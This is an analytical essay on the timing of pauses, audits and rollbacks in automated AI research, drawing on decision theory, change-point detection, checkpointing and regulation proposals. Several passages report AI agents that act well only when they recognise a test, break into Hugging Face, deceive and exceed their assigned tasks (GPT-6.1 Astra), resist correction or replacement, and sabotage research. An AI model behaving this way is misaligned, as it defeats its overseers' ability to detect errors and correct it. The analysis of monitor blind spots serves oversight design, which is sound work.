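Nobody has measured how much faster safety research will go once the real system exists. The optimal delays depend largely on the assumed lengths of the phases, so a planner who expected a two-year burst of safety progress would wait longer than one who expected a three-month burst. If there were no burst and risk fell by 5% a year, the optimal wait in Bostrom's second model would be 8.8 years from an initial risk of 50%, and zero from 20%. He advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers in the online version of *Optimal Timing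 for Superintelligence*.

The planner in these models also always knows how much safety progress has been made. If researchers believe they have cut a risk from 50% to 26%, but half of that reduction isn't real, the true risk is 38%. A contaminated research program could mislead them in this way, since its safety results may also depend on the hidden error.

The testing model has a similar weakness, because it assumes that a riskier system always fails more often. Suppose a dangerous system can recognize half of the tests and behave well in them. A pass on the first test should then lower the planner's estimate from 40% only to 34%. A planner who assumes the system can't recognize tests would lower it to 24%, and would also see passes in 80% of cases instead of 60%. Responding to test results would then speed up some of the launches it should delay.

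Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Computer hardware and algorithms may keep improving while companies hold back their systems, which would make progress more abrupt when the pause ends. A short pause could also become permanent if people postpone the launch each time its date arrives. He therefore finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

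### From launching a system to halting research

Bostrom uses "pause" to mean a delay in deployment during which research continues. The delay is worthwhile because safety work goes unusually fast during that period. If AI agents do most of the safety work, halting the automated research program would stop the progress that justifies the delay. His model therefore supports withholding a finished system much more directly than it supports halting research. The argument for a halt is strongest when the overseers suspect that the safety work is contaminated, because further work may then only appear to make progress.

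Most of Bostrom's scenarios also leave out danger from AI before the launch, which makes a fast approach look safer than it is. In one variant, he doubles the death rate once the system exists, because AI close to that level could spread bioweapons or help start a war. This shortens the best delay, since a successful launch would end the danger. But the research can also do harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. And if each batch of work brings hidden errors, working faster gives people less time to notice them without reducing their number.

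A research program may have no single moment when the real system arrives. The nearest equivalent is the point just before a step the overseers can't undo, such as releasing a model trained on the program's results. Auditing then lets them use the best tools available, but they will have more work to check, and more of it may depend on the same error.

Comparing the gain from a month's delay with the loss also works well for deciding when to halt a research program. Even a model that includes every death during a delay can justify a halt on modest suspicion. In Bostrom's second model, with a launch risk of 20%, a month's delay gives each person about a 0.2% chance of dying before the launch, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk by more than about 0.16 percentage points. Suppose that a hidden error in the research program would add 20 percentage points to the launch risk, and that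 a month-long audit has a sensitivity of 30%. If the overseers can correct whatever they find without further delay, the audit is worthwhile once their suspicion exceeds 2.7%. At a sensitivity of 80%, the threshold is 1%.

The case for pausing late depends on a later audit. Suppose the overseers will audit the program just before launch whether or not they audit it today, that the later audit will catch 80% of contaminated programs, and that the error does no further damage until then. An audit today then helps only with the 20% of contaminated programs that the later audit would miss. If today's audit catches 30% of contaminated programs, the probability of contamination needed to justify it rises from 2.7% to 13%. If Dickens is right that a late pause may prove impossible, and the later audit never takes place, the threshold falls back to 2.7%.

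## The case for running until an alarm and then rolling back

A fourth group would let the program run at full speed instead of choosing a date to halt it. A monitor would automatically check the agents' work, and when it raised an alarm, they would return the program to a checkpoint. They argue that advance caution slows the work every week, even though most weeks introduce no error, while a rollback loses work only when something has gone wrong.

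Suppose a serious error enters the program in 1% of weeks, and finding it and redoing the affected work takes three weeks. Errors then use up 3% of the program's time on average. A precaution that slows the agents by more than 3% loses more work than it saves, even if it prevents every error. Requiring people to review each result before the agents may build on it would slow them far more than that.

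Stopping has also become quick. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI can stop the output of a research workload within 35 seconds of an order, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI also encrypts checkpoints, monitors everything the agents do, including their written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before internal use.

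If a rollback restored everything, continuing would not close off any options, and the Arrow–Fisher–Henry argument for waiting would no longer apply. But the alarm must come before the damage spreads beyond what a checkpoint can restore, so the case for continuing depends heavily on how soon the monitor detects an error.

### Detecting a change at an unknown time

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. A machine works normally until, at some unobserved moment, it begins to make bad parts. An inspector who stops the machine before then interrupts good production, but any delay afterward lets bad parts pile up. Unlike in Wald's test, the true state can change while the inspector is watching.

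*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) credits the solution to the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, who published it in the early 1960s. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the loss that Shiryaev minimized as

P(*T* < ν) + λE[(*T* − ν)⁺],

where ν is the time of the change and *T* is the time at which the inspector stops. The first term is the probability of a false alarm. The second is the average delay after a real change, multiplied by a weight λ for how bad each period of delay is compared with a false alarm. Shiryaev assumed that the change has the same hazard, ρ, in every period. The best rule is then to stop once the probability that the change has already happened reaches a threshold, a result that *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) states as a theorem. For a research program, that probability is the overseers' suspicion,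 *p*.

The rule can require a halt even without a monitor. Suppose ρ is 1% a week and ten weeks of delay are as bad as one false alarm, so λ is 0.1. Waiting another week adds an expected λ*p* to the loss from delay and lowers the chance of a false alarm by ρ(1 − *p*). The overseers should stop when the first amount exceeds the second, which happens once their suspicion *p* passes 9.1%. It does so in week 10, even if they have seen no evidence of an error.

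The threshold also limits the share of rollbacks that are mistaken. In the worked example, overseers roll back when suspicion reaches 32%, so up to 68% of their rollbacks will discard a clean program. That can still be the right policy when a missed error does much more harm than a needless rollback.

Unlike Shiryaev's rule, E. S. Page's cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, does not require an estimate of how often errors enter. It adds up the logarithm of how much more likely each observation is after a change than before one, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and stops when the total passes a limit.

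### Suspicion when no alarm sounds

Suppose again that errors enter with a probability of 1% a week. Each week, the overseers should first raise their suspicion to allow for a new error:

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)ρ.

They should then lower it if the monitor raised no alarm. If the monitor catches a contaminated program with probability *d* each week and never raises a false alarm, Shiryaev's update gives a new suspicion of

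*q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *qd*).

The table shows suspicion in a program that starts clean and never sets off an alarm.

| Weeks without an alarm | No monitor | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 10.5% | 8.0% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 26 | 23.0% | 13.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 52 | 40.7% | 17.3% | 4.0% | 1.0% |

Without a monitor, suspicion passes 10% in week 11, so from then on the overseers should audit the results before using them. With a monitor, suspicion levels off at ρ(1 − *d*)/(*d*(1 − ρ)), where another week without an alarm lowers it as much as the chance of a new error raises it. This level is about 1% when *d* is 0.5 and 4% when *d* is 0.2.

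In the worked example, pausing for an audit was worthwhile when suspicion was above 1.4%. Suspicion stays below that level indefinitely with the better monitor, but passes it in the second week with the weaker one, as early as with no monitor. To keep suspicion below the threshold, a monitor must catch at least 42% of contaminated programs each week, or 60% if errors enter twice as often.

The 1.4% threshold is only a one-step approximation here, because it comes from a single decision about one batch and ignores errors the monitor may still catch before anyone relies on the results. If the overseers will use the results in three weeks, a monitor with *d* = 0.2 will catch about half of the existing errors by then, provided it and the audit catch errors independently. The audit threshold then rises to 2.7%, which is still below the long-run suspicion of 4%. If nobody needs the results for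 five weeks or more, the threshold is above 4% and the audit can wait.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the monitor has an independent chance of catching each error every week. In practice, an error that escaped it last week may escape it again for the same reason. Suppose the monitor immediately catches half of all errors and can never detect the other half. It still catches a new error half the time, but suspicion no longer settles at 1%, because more weeks without an alarm provide no evidence about the errors it cannot detect. Suspicion passes 1.4% in week 3 and 10% in week 22, and reaches 23% after a year.

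The overseers still need scheduled audits if their monitor is weak or has a blind spot. Those audits should use different methods from the monitor so that they do not miss the same errors.

### What to do when an alarm sounds

Real monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of detecting contamination each week and gives a false alarm in 5% of clean weeks. An alarm is then ten times as likely in a contaminated program as in a clean one. After a long run of weeks without an alarm, the first alarm raises the probability of contamination from about 1% to 18%, and a second alarm the following week raises it to 70%.

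In the worked example, pausing for an audit is the better choice when the chance of a real error is 18%. At 70%, rolling back is better, unless the overseers can repeat independent audits. Rolling back after every alarm would waste a lot of good work, because at these rates there would be between two and three false alarms a year but only about one real error every two years.

If the overseers demand stronger evidence before they act, they will catch real errors later. Halme and Koivunen report a lower bound on this delay, due to Tze Leung Lai, that grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. With this monitor, once false alarms are rare, making them ten times rarer adds at least 2.8 weeks to the delay. If the monitor caught only 20% of contaminated programs a week, the same reduction in false alarms would add more than 16 weeks. With a weak monitor, the overseers must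 therefore accept either many needless halts or very late detection of real errors.

Frequent false alarms can also make monitoring worse. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, warns that they lead to complacency, and that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process once its first few outputs turn out well. Even a true alarm may not reveal how to fix the problem.

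People could not replace the automatic monitor by reading more. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. A thousand full-time researchers could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. Any human review must therefore rely on summaries, and Lermen points out that building a reliable AI overseer to write them is an unsolved goal of alignment research.

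### When damage outruns detection

In Shiryaev's loss, every week of delay is equally harmful. Halme and Koivunen note that this can be wrong when a change sets off a cascade, as in a power grid. They describe a version of CUSUM by H. Vincent Poor in which the penalty for delay grows exponentially. An error in a research program can cascade in the same way if later work keeps building on it.

Suppose the damage from an undetected error grows by a factor β each week, and the monitor has a probability *d* of catching the error each week. After *n* weeks, the chance that the error is still undetected is (1 − *d*)ⁿ, and the damage has grown to βⁿ times its original size. The expected damage from errors still undetected at that age is therefore proportional to [β(1 − *d*)]ⁿ, which shrinks as *n* increases if β(1 − *d*) is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1.

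A monitor with *d* = 0.2 therefore keeps expected damage under control only if damage grows by less than 25% a week. With *d* = 0.5, the limit rises to a doubling each week. Growth of 25% a week would multiply the damage ninefold in ten weeks, which seems fast for a typical finding but plausible for a flaw in a tool that every agent uses. Being easy to roll back is a poor reason to skip checking such a tool before the agents adopt it.

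### How often to save and check

People who run long calculations on supercomputers have studied a similar problem for decades. They save the state of the calculation at intervals so that a failure does not force them to start over. In choosing the interval, they trade off the time spent saving against the work they would have to redo after a failure.

John Young worked out the best interval for visible crashes in 1974. Let *C* be the time needed to save, *T* the interval between saves and *m* the average time between crashes. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the time. A crash comes halfway through an interval on average, so redoing the lost work takes up another *T*/(2*m*). The total is lowest when the two shares are equal, at

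*T* = √(2*Cm*).

A silent error lets the calculation continue and corrupts its results. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, study schemes in which a verification finds such errors. Suppose a verification takes time *V* and always comes just before a save. However early in the interval the error struck, nobody finds out until the end, so the whole interval is lost. Apart from the time needed to restart, the share of time lost is

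(*V* + *C*)/*T* + *T*/*m*.

This is lowest when *T* is the square root of (*V* + *C*)*m*. Since the error rate is 1/*m*, the best interval is

*T* = √((*V* + *C*)/error rate).

If verification and saving together take one day and errors enter at a rate of 1% a day, the best interval is √(1/0.01), or 10 days. The program then loses 10% of its time to verifying and saving and 10% to redoing work. If the errors were visible crashes and saving took a day, Young's formula would give an interval of 14 days and a total loss of 14%.

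The error rate in this example is about seven times the 1% a week used earlier. At the lower rate, the interval lengthens to 26 days and the loss falls to under 8%. For a research program, this suggests a thorough one-day audit about every four weeks, or more often if errors do harm beyond the work they spoil.

### Why one checkpoint is not enough

If every check were perfect, the overseers would need only the latest checkpoint, because they would have saved it just after proving that the program was clean. If checks can miss errors, they may save a contaminated state believing it is sound, and every later checkpoint will contain the same error until a check catches it.

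Suppose each check independently catches a share *v* of contaminated programs. Catching an error then takes 1/*v* checks on average, so the average loss rises from *T* to *T*/*v*. The best interval becomes √(*v*(*V* + *C*)*m*). The table uses the same figures as before (one day per check and an error rate of 1% a day). It is also based on the assumption that the overseers can tell which checkpoint is clean once they know about the error.

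| Share of contaminated programs each check catches | Best interval | Time lost to checks and repeated work | Checkpoints needed for a 99% chance that one is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 days | 20% | 1 |
| 80% | 8.9 days | 22% | 3 |
| 50% | 7.1 days | 28% | 7 |
| 20% | 4.5 days | 45% | 21 |

If the checks are weaker, the overseers should run them more often and need to keep many more old copies. With checks that catch 20%, the 21 copies go back about three months.

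Aupy and colleagues give an example in which better equipment makes recovery less likely. They model a ten-day job on a machine that has a silent error about every nine hours and detects it about 18 minutes later on average. Saving a checkpoint takes ten minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is about 100 minutes, and the operators keep the last three. The chance that an error leaves them without a clean checkpoint at some point in the job is 1 in 2,617.

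If saving and recovery become ten times faster, the best interval between saves falls to under 35 minutes. The three copies then cover a much shorter period, while errors take just as long to appear, so the chance of having no clean copy rises to one half. Returning to an interval of nearly two hours lowers that chance to 1 in 10,000, but wastes 15% of the time instead of just under 10%.

A laboratory that saves its program every hour and deletes copies after a week would have 168 checkpoints but no protection against an error that takes a month to find. Keeping some much older copies would help more than saving more often, and Aupy and colleagues suggest studying schemes that do this.

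### How far to roll back

How far the overseers must roll back depends on when the error entered, which may be long before the alarm. If an agent made a mistake yesterday, they lose a day of work. If the mistake was in the data the program started with, they may have to discard everything, even though the alarm looks the same.

Early errors can be the hardest to detect. Halme and Koivunen simulated four detection rules, including CUSUM and Shiryaev's, and all four were slowest to detect a change at the very start, because their running totals were still far from the alarm threshold. In a research program, later work has also had the most time to build on the earliest errors.

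When an alarm doesn't show when the error began, the monitor's past detection rate can be used to make a rough estimate. If the monitor catches half of contaminated programs each week, the chance that the error was present for at least *k* weeks before the week of the alarm is 0.5ᵏ. If it catches a fifth, the chance is 0.8ᵏ. Rolling back four weeks therefore has about a 94% chance of reaching a clean state in the first case and 59% in the second.

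Rolling back an extra week discards good work but makes a clean restart more likely. Suppose a week of work is worth 1 and restarting from a contaminated checkpoint loses 90. The overseers should then go back another week as long as this reduces the chance of a contaminated restart by more than 1/90. With the better monitor, they should go back 6 weeks, which leaves a 1.6% chance that the restored program is contaminated. They should go back 13 weeks with the weaker one, which leaves a 5.5% chance, still above the 1.4% audit threshold.

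Finding out when the error began can save much of that work. Aupy and colleagues describe restoring the latest checkpoint, verifying it and moving back until one passes. A binary search is quicker. The overseers test the middle checkpoint, then keep halving whichever section contains the change from clean to contaminated. They can search 64 checkpoints this way with six tests. By then they also know what to look for, so their tests are more reliable than the original audit. The search fails if the test itself is faulty, for instance if a benchmark has wrong answers, because contaminated checkpoints may then pass.

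The search also requires a checkpoint from before the error. Saving code takes seconds, but auditing a body of research may take weeks, so it makes sense to save many times between audits and verify the copies only if trouble appears. In one case that Aupy and colleagues calculate, saving takes 6 seconds and verification takes 100, and it is best to verify only at every third checkpoint.

Overseers may also be able to discard only a faulty result and those that relied on it. To do this, they need a record of what each experiment depended on, including ideas an agent took from another agent's notes without copying any code. If the record is missing a dependency, some contaminated results would remain.

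### What a rollback can and cannot undo

A laboratory can restore model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), code and datasets exactly if it has kept clean copies. It cannot recover the computing time, but it can redo the work. The fourth group's argument is strongest in these cases.

Once a result is public, a retraction may not reach everyone who used it. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. A rollback also cannot remove what people have learned. Rivals will remember a method that worked, and the overseers may keep believing a false result that shaped their plans. When they discard the work, the overseers should keep a record of what went wrong so that the agents do not repeat it.

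Research can have irreversible effects even if no model is released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests with reduced safeguards. Rolling the models back could not undo that intrusion. Agents that can break into a laboratory's own research infrastructure, as these did, might also be able to reach the checkpoints or the monitor.

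Lermen's main worry is that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might resist correction and prevent its own replacement. Developers now expect to be able to revert to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause, but such a system might leave them with none of these options. The plan to run until an alarm and then roll back would then fail when people most needed it.

Even without such a system, the chance that errors escape can matter more than the work they spoil. Suppose that each week there is a 5% chance that the program's results leave the laboratory, through publication or release, before the monitor's weekly check. About 10% of errors would then escape before a monitor with *d* = 0.5 caught them, and 21% would escape with *d* = 0.2. If each escape loses 90, the average loss per error is 8.6 with the first monitor and 18.8 with the second, compared with a loss of 3 from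 redoing three weeks of work at 1 a week.

An audit with a sensitivity of 0.8 before each release would reduce these losses by 80%. Results leave the laboratory about once every 20 weeks, so the audit would be needed only that often. The overseers could then rely on alarms and rollbacks for internal work and still check it before taking any irreversible step.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

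OpenAI stopped at such a point in September 2026. It scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

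The decision shows that a leading laboratory will give up a release close to its launch date because of test results. Reversing course was also much easier before the launch than it would have been afterwards, when customers would have depended on the model.

But OpenAI halted a release, not its research program. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company would turn to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Any hidden error in the research behind GPT-6.1 Astra could still affect those models.

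OpenAI's two-week training pause after the Hugging Face attack was closer to halting a program after an alarm. OpenAI then resumed smaller-scale work but held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28. The agents had already broken into another company's systems before OpenAI paused anything.

The Astra case also gives little evidence of how many errors such tests miss. One shelved model shows that the tests can catch a problem, but estimating their sensitivity would require knowing how many faulty models had passed. According to Zeff, GPT-6.1 Astra stood out because it was worse than its predecessor in two areas. Such a comparison can miss a flaw that both models inherited from the same earlier research.

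## The case for setting limits in advance

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had both run the tests and decided what counted as failing. A fifth group doubts that this arrangement will work under pressure. People who run a research program know more about it than outsiders do, but they also gain more from continuing. This group therefore wants overseers to set the conditions for halting before anyone knows which project they will stop.

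The argument holds even if everyone is honest. In the worked example, overseers without an audit should stop building on the results once their suspicion passes 10%. A laboratory that bears only a third of the loss would gain 10 if the suspicion is wrong and lose 30 if it is right, so its own cut-off is 25%. At a suspicion of 20%, using the results has an expected value of 2 to the laboratory and −10 to society. The laboratory and the overseers can therefore disagree about halting even when both reason correctly from the same evidence, and the laboratory has the evidence and makes the decision.

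The drawback of a rule is that overseers can't act on what they learn later. Suppose suspicion will turn out to be either 2% or 30%, with even odds, and no audit is possible. Impartial overseers would continue in the first case, which is worth 8, and roll back in the second, which is worth 0, for an average of 4. A rule that always requires a rollback is worth 0. Overseers who continue whatever they find average −6. The rule is therefore better than relying on judgment only if the overseers are more than 40% likely to continue regardless.

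A good audit makes the rule much less wasteful. If the audit has a sensitivity of 0.8, pausing for it is the best choice at both 2% and 30% suspicion, so a rule that requires an audit matches what impartial overseers would do anyway. Advance rules work best for decisions like this, where the right action is the same over a wide range of suspicion.

### A quota for developers who know more

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn about a technology, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything. Development is irreversible, because people who have learned to build something can't unlearn it. At any given level of optimism, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, perhaps because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator judges each rule by its worst case,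 the way of learning that would leave society worst off under that rule.

Under the best rule in their model, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, pays no further tax on research up to a hard quota, and can do no research beyond it. Below the quota, no running tax or subsidy distorts the developer's choice, so it responds fully to bad news. If the news is bad enough to make the developer stop, the more cautious regulator would want to stop too. The regulator can therefore let the developer decide whether to stop early, and needs the quota only to stop a developer that wants to keep going.

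The quota guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the developer is just hopeful enough to continue when the regulator, with the same belief, would stop. In the worst case under a tax proportional to the amount of research, the developer learns nothing at first. After that, bad news could arrive at any time, and each stretch without it reassures the developer just enough to continue. Society's losses can then have no upper bound. A contaminated research program could follow the same course, since a hidden error may produce no bad news until late.

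A running tax also requires the regulator to know the developer's interests. In the worked example, a tax of 6 on each batch of results would make a laboratory that bears a third of the loss stop when its suspicion reaches 10%, as society would want. If the laboratory bears only a ninth of the loss, it will continue until its suspicion reaches 20%. A limit of, say, 20 batches between outside audits would apply however the laboratory valued the outcomes. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a fee with a hard quota is still the best rule when the regulator is unsure of both the developer's payoffs and what it will learn.

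If the regulator can also learn, the quota should rise and fall only with the regulator's own belief about safety, and not with anything else, such as a developer's assurances. Regulators therefore need their own experts to have a sound basis for changing the limit.

### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* adds time to this model, so people can learn by waiting as well as by scaling the technology up. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit instead of a single quota. The limit caps how far the developer may scale by each date, and it changes as the regulator learns. For example, an automated research program might be allowed 1,000 agents this month and 2,000 next month, unless an audit finds problems.

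To set the cap, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in their first theorem that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee across all the ways the developer might learn and all the preferences they consider.

If the developer knows nothing more than the regulator, no rule can do better than the regulator's own preferred path, so that path is the most any rule can guarantee. If the developer does know more and scales up as fast as the cap allows, society still gets that path. If it goes slower, it must have seen bad news or want to keep its options open in case bad news comes. The regulator is more cautious than the developer, so it benefits from this restraint too. The developer's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the guarantee.

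The second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would do at least as well in every case it considers possible and better in some. The regulator can therefore adopt the adaptive speed limit without binding itself, because it will have no reason to abandon it later. This matters because developers who foresee a change of rule may alter their behavior to influence it.

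Both theorems assume a regulator that shares society's interests and can fully enforce the cap. They don't show that a laboratory would respect a speed limit it set for itself, since it has the developer's preferences. The model also assumes that the technology can't be reversed. Overseers who could reliably roll a program back might reasonably allow it to go faster.

### From conditional pauses to pacing

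The practical proposals are older than this theory. In 2023, when some people were calling for an immediate halt to large AI experiments, *Coordinated Pausing* proposed a scheme in which evaluations of AI models would determine when developers paused together. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Supporters of conditional pauses expected them to win wider backing than an immediate pause, because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing.

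The idea returned in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. According to the statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, although both would gain from cooperating.

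The Decoder points out that the statement calls only for the ability to brake, not for a pause, and that its signatories disagree among themselves. In real-options terms, the ability to brake is an option. In the earlier example of a strong audit at a suspicion of 8%, the audit gained 4.76 if the overseers could still halt the program when the audit became available. Tools that raised the chance of being able to halt from 30% to 80% would be worth half of that, or 2.38, even before anyone decided to use them.

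### Four ways to pace a laboratory

A week after the statement, the AI Futures Project published four options that the US government could impose on its own companies. It recommends starting with the simplest and moving toward the fourth, using either the second or the third along the way, but not both. In this table, inference means running finished models for customers.

| Option | Example | What auditors would have to check |
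|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to inference | That none goes to improving models |
| Minimum shares | 70% for inference, 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its computing power |
| Older models for research | Only models trained at least nine months ago may work on AI research | Which models do the research |
| Limit on risk | Less than a 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk, as outside assessors judge it |

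The second option requires companies to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it from capability research. A company that used its safety share to make its models more capable would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its competitors. The AI Futures Project would initially set this share at about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

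The third option is the most relevant to an automated research program. It delays when AI agents become capable enough to sabotage research or train the next model to serve their own goals. It also slows progress most when AI is advancing fastest, so people who doubt that research will speed up much have less reason to object to it.

The AI Futures Project thinks the fourth option would be best if regulators could carry it out competently, because it rewards companies for reducing risk as well as for slowing down. If a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, the safest response is to withdraw that model, which a limit on computing power doesn't require. The AI Futures Project calls the 1% threshold enormously high, and notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours.

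The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, objects that "pacing" could mean almost anything and that the July statement doesn't justify its claims. It proposes an if-then version, in which experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a program crossed a threshold, the government would encourage the company to move staff and computing power into safety research, defenses against new AI capabilities, or wider use of existing models. Under this proposal, AI could still advance much faster than it does today.

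An if-then rule, which requires a halt only if a set threshold is reached, may be easier to agree on than an immediate halt, because people who expect different futures can accept the same rule. Suppose a company would lose 3 units of value by halting. A skeptic who sees a 5% chance of reaching the threshold expects to lose only 0.15 units by agreeing to the rule. Someone who thinks the threshold will probably be reached gets the protection of a halt if it is.

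However, the proposal leaves room to reconsider after a threshold is crossed. The Institute for Progress wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines that include thresholds and required levels of human oversight, but it doesn't ask anyone to commit to following them. Crossing a threshold would only trigger consideration of a shift in resources. The room to reconsider makes it easier to correct a badly chosen threshold, but it also gives a company time to argue that it should be an exception.

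### When slowing down increases risk

A limit on speed can make a program more dangerous. Gan shows why with a model of a laboratory that divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the monthly danger of running an AI system with a given level of capability, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a more capable one. Step hazard depends on the size of the increase in capability, regardless of how long it takes. Climbers similarly face one danger for each day they spend high on a mountain and another for each stretch they climb.

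Suppose a model carries a state hazard of 0.5% a month, and the step to its successor adds 3%. A laboratory that takes six months to make the step faces a total hazard of 6%. If it takes a year, the total is 9%. The slower path is safer only if the extra six months produce enough safety research to bring that total below 6%.

A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Let *w* be the monthly hazard of standing still, *A* the total hazard still ahead, and *m* the monthly gain in safety knowledge, which is roughly the share by which a month of research lowers all later hazard. If the laboratory resumes the same path after the pause, the pause lowers total hazard when

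*mA* > *w*.

Gan's scenario runs for 18 months at full speed, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.119 from the total hazard and adds only 0.002. Toward the end, the current model is dangerous, and new knowledge can prevent less because little hazard remains ahead. After month 15.9, a pause with the usual amount of safety research increases the total hazard.

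If the total hazard is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a total hazard of 1.386 means a 75% chance. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers *H* to 0.511 and the probability to 40%.

That fall from 75% to 40% is an assumption of the model, so it isn't evidence for a pause. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, which guessed that a regime of risk limits might reduce the danger by that much. Gan treated the regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power doesn't grow, and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce the same result. Each month at the usual level of effort would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan calls this the fitted productivity and compares other possibilities with it.

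### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Proposals for pacing usually promise to keep risk below some level and to avoid falling too far behind a rival. Gan asks under what conditions a regulator can guarantee both without knowing how productive safety research will be.

In the scenario, total hazard must stay below 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, which is about how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up. Without safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it about 5.8 times.

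At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, so the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. The minimum productivity is therefore 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. Below that, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline, and the regulator must raise the ceiling, extend the deadline or find a better way to do safety research.

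Even 0.57 is optimistic, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the new models. Gan therefore looks for a workable policy and finds one called learn-then-replay. For the first year, the laboratory spends all its computing power on safety research and doesn't advance its models. It then follows its original development schedule, 12 months late.

The laboratory's supply of computing power quadruples during the first year, so keeping capability research on its original schedule in the second phase takes only 12.5% of the supply instead of 50%. The rest can go to more safety research.

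This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a rule that works nor shows that none exists. Learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe at 0.69 and a 2% risk at the fitted value.

Customers would receive nothing for 30 months but lose only 13% of the value of five years of service, because computing power grows so fast and models improve so much that most of that value comes in the later years. They would lose all of the value from the first two years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning would reduce customers' loss to 4.1% of the five-year value and leave an 8% risk.

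Evidence about safety productivity therefore has a high value of information. It can show that the two promises are compatible and reduce what customers must give up. But if a hidden error made half of the apparent progress false, productivity that appeared to match the fitted value would actually be 0.5, which is too low to keep both promises under any rule.

The result also assumes that early safety research helps protect much more capable models. If half the knowledge from that research stops being useful as capability rises, learn-then-replay needs productivity above the fitted value.

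### A hazard nobody can measure

The main inputs all come from the AI Futures Project, which gave its figures for the length of the full-speed period and the risk with and without regulation "for the sake of example". It said that it was highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan cites much lower estimates of the danger, including a group of forecasters who gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the ceiling falls in proportion to the starting risk, the required productivity stays the same, but a regulator who starts from a 5% risk has much less reason to make customers wait.

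Regulators couldn't check whether a program was staying under a monthly ceiling on catastrophe risk just by observing outcomes. A year without a catastrophe is only about 1.6 times as likely at a risk of 1% a month as at 5%, and evidence from a catastrophe would come too late.

Outside assessors would have to estimate the risk instead. The AI Futures Project wants to give several assessors the same access to a company that its employees have, then average their estimates. It admits that companies would press the assessors for favorable results, and that a government could use such subjective judgments against a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are cruder but harder for a biased regulator to misuse.

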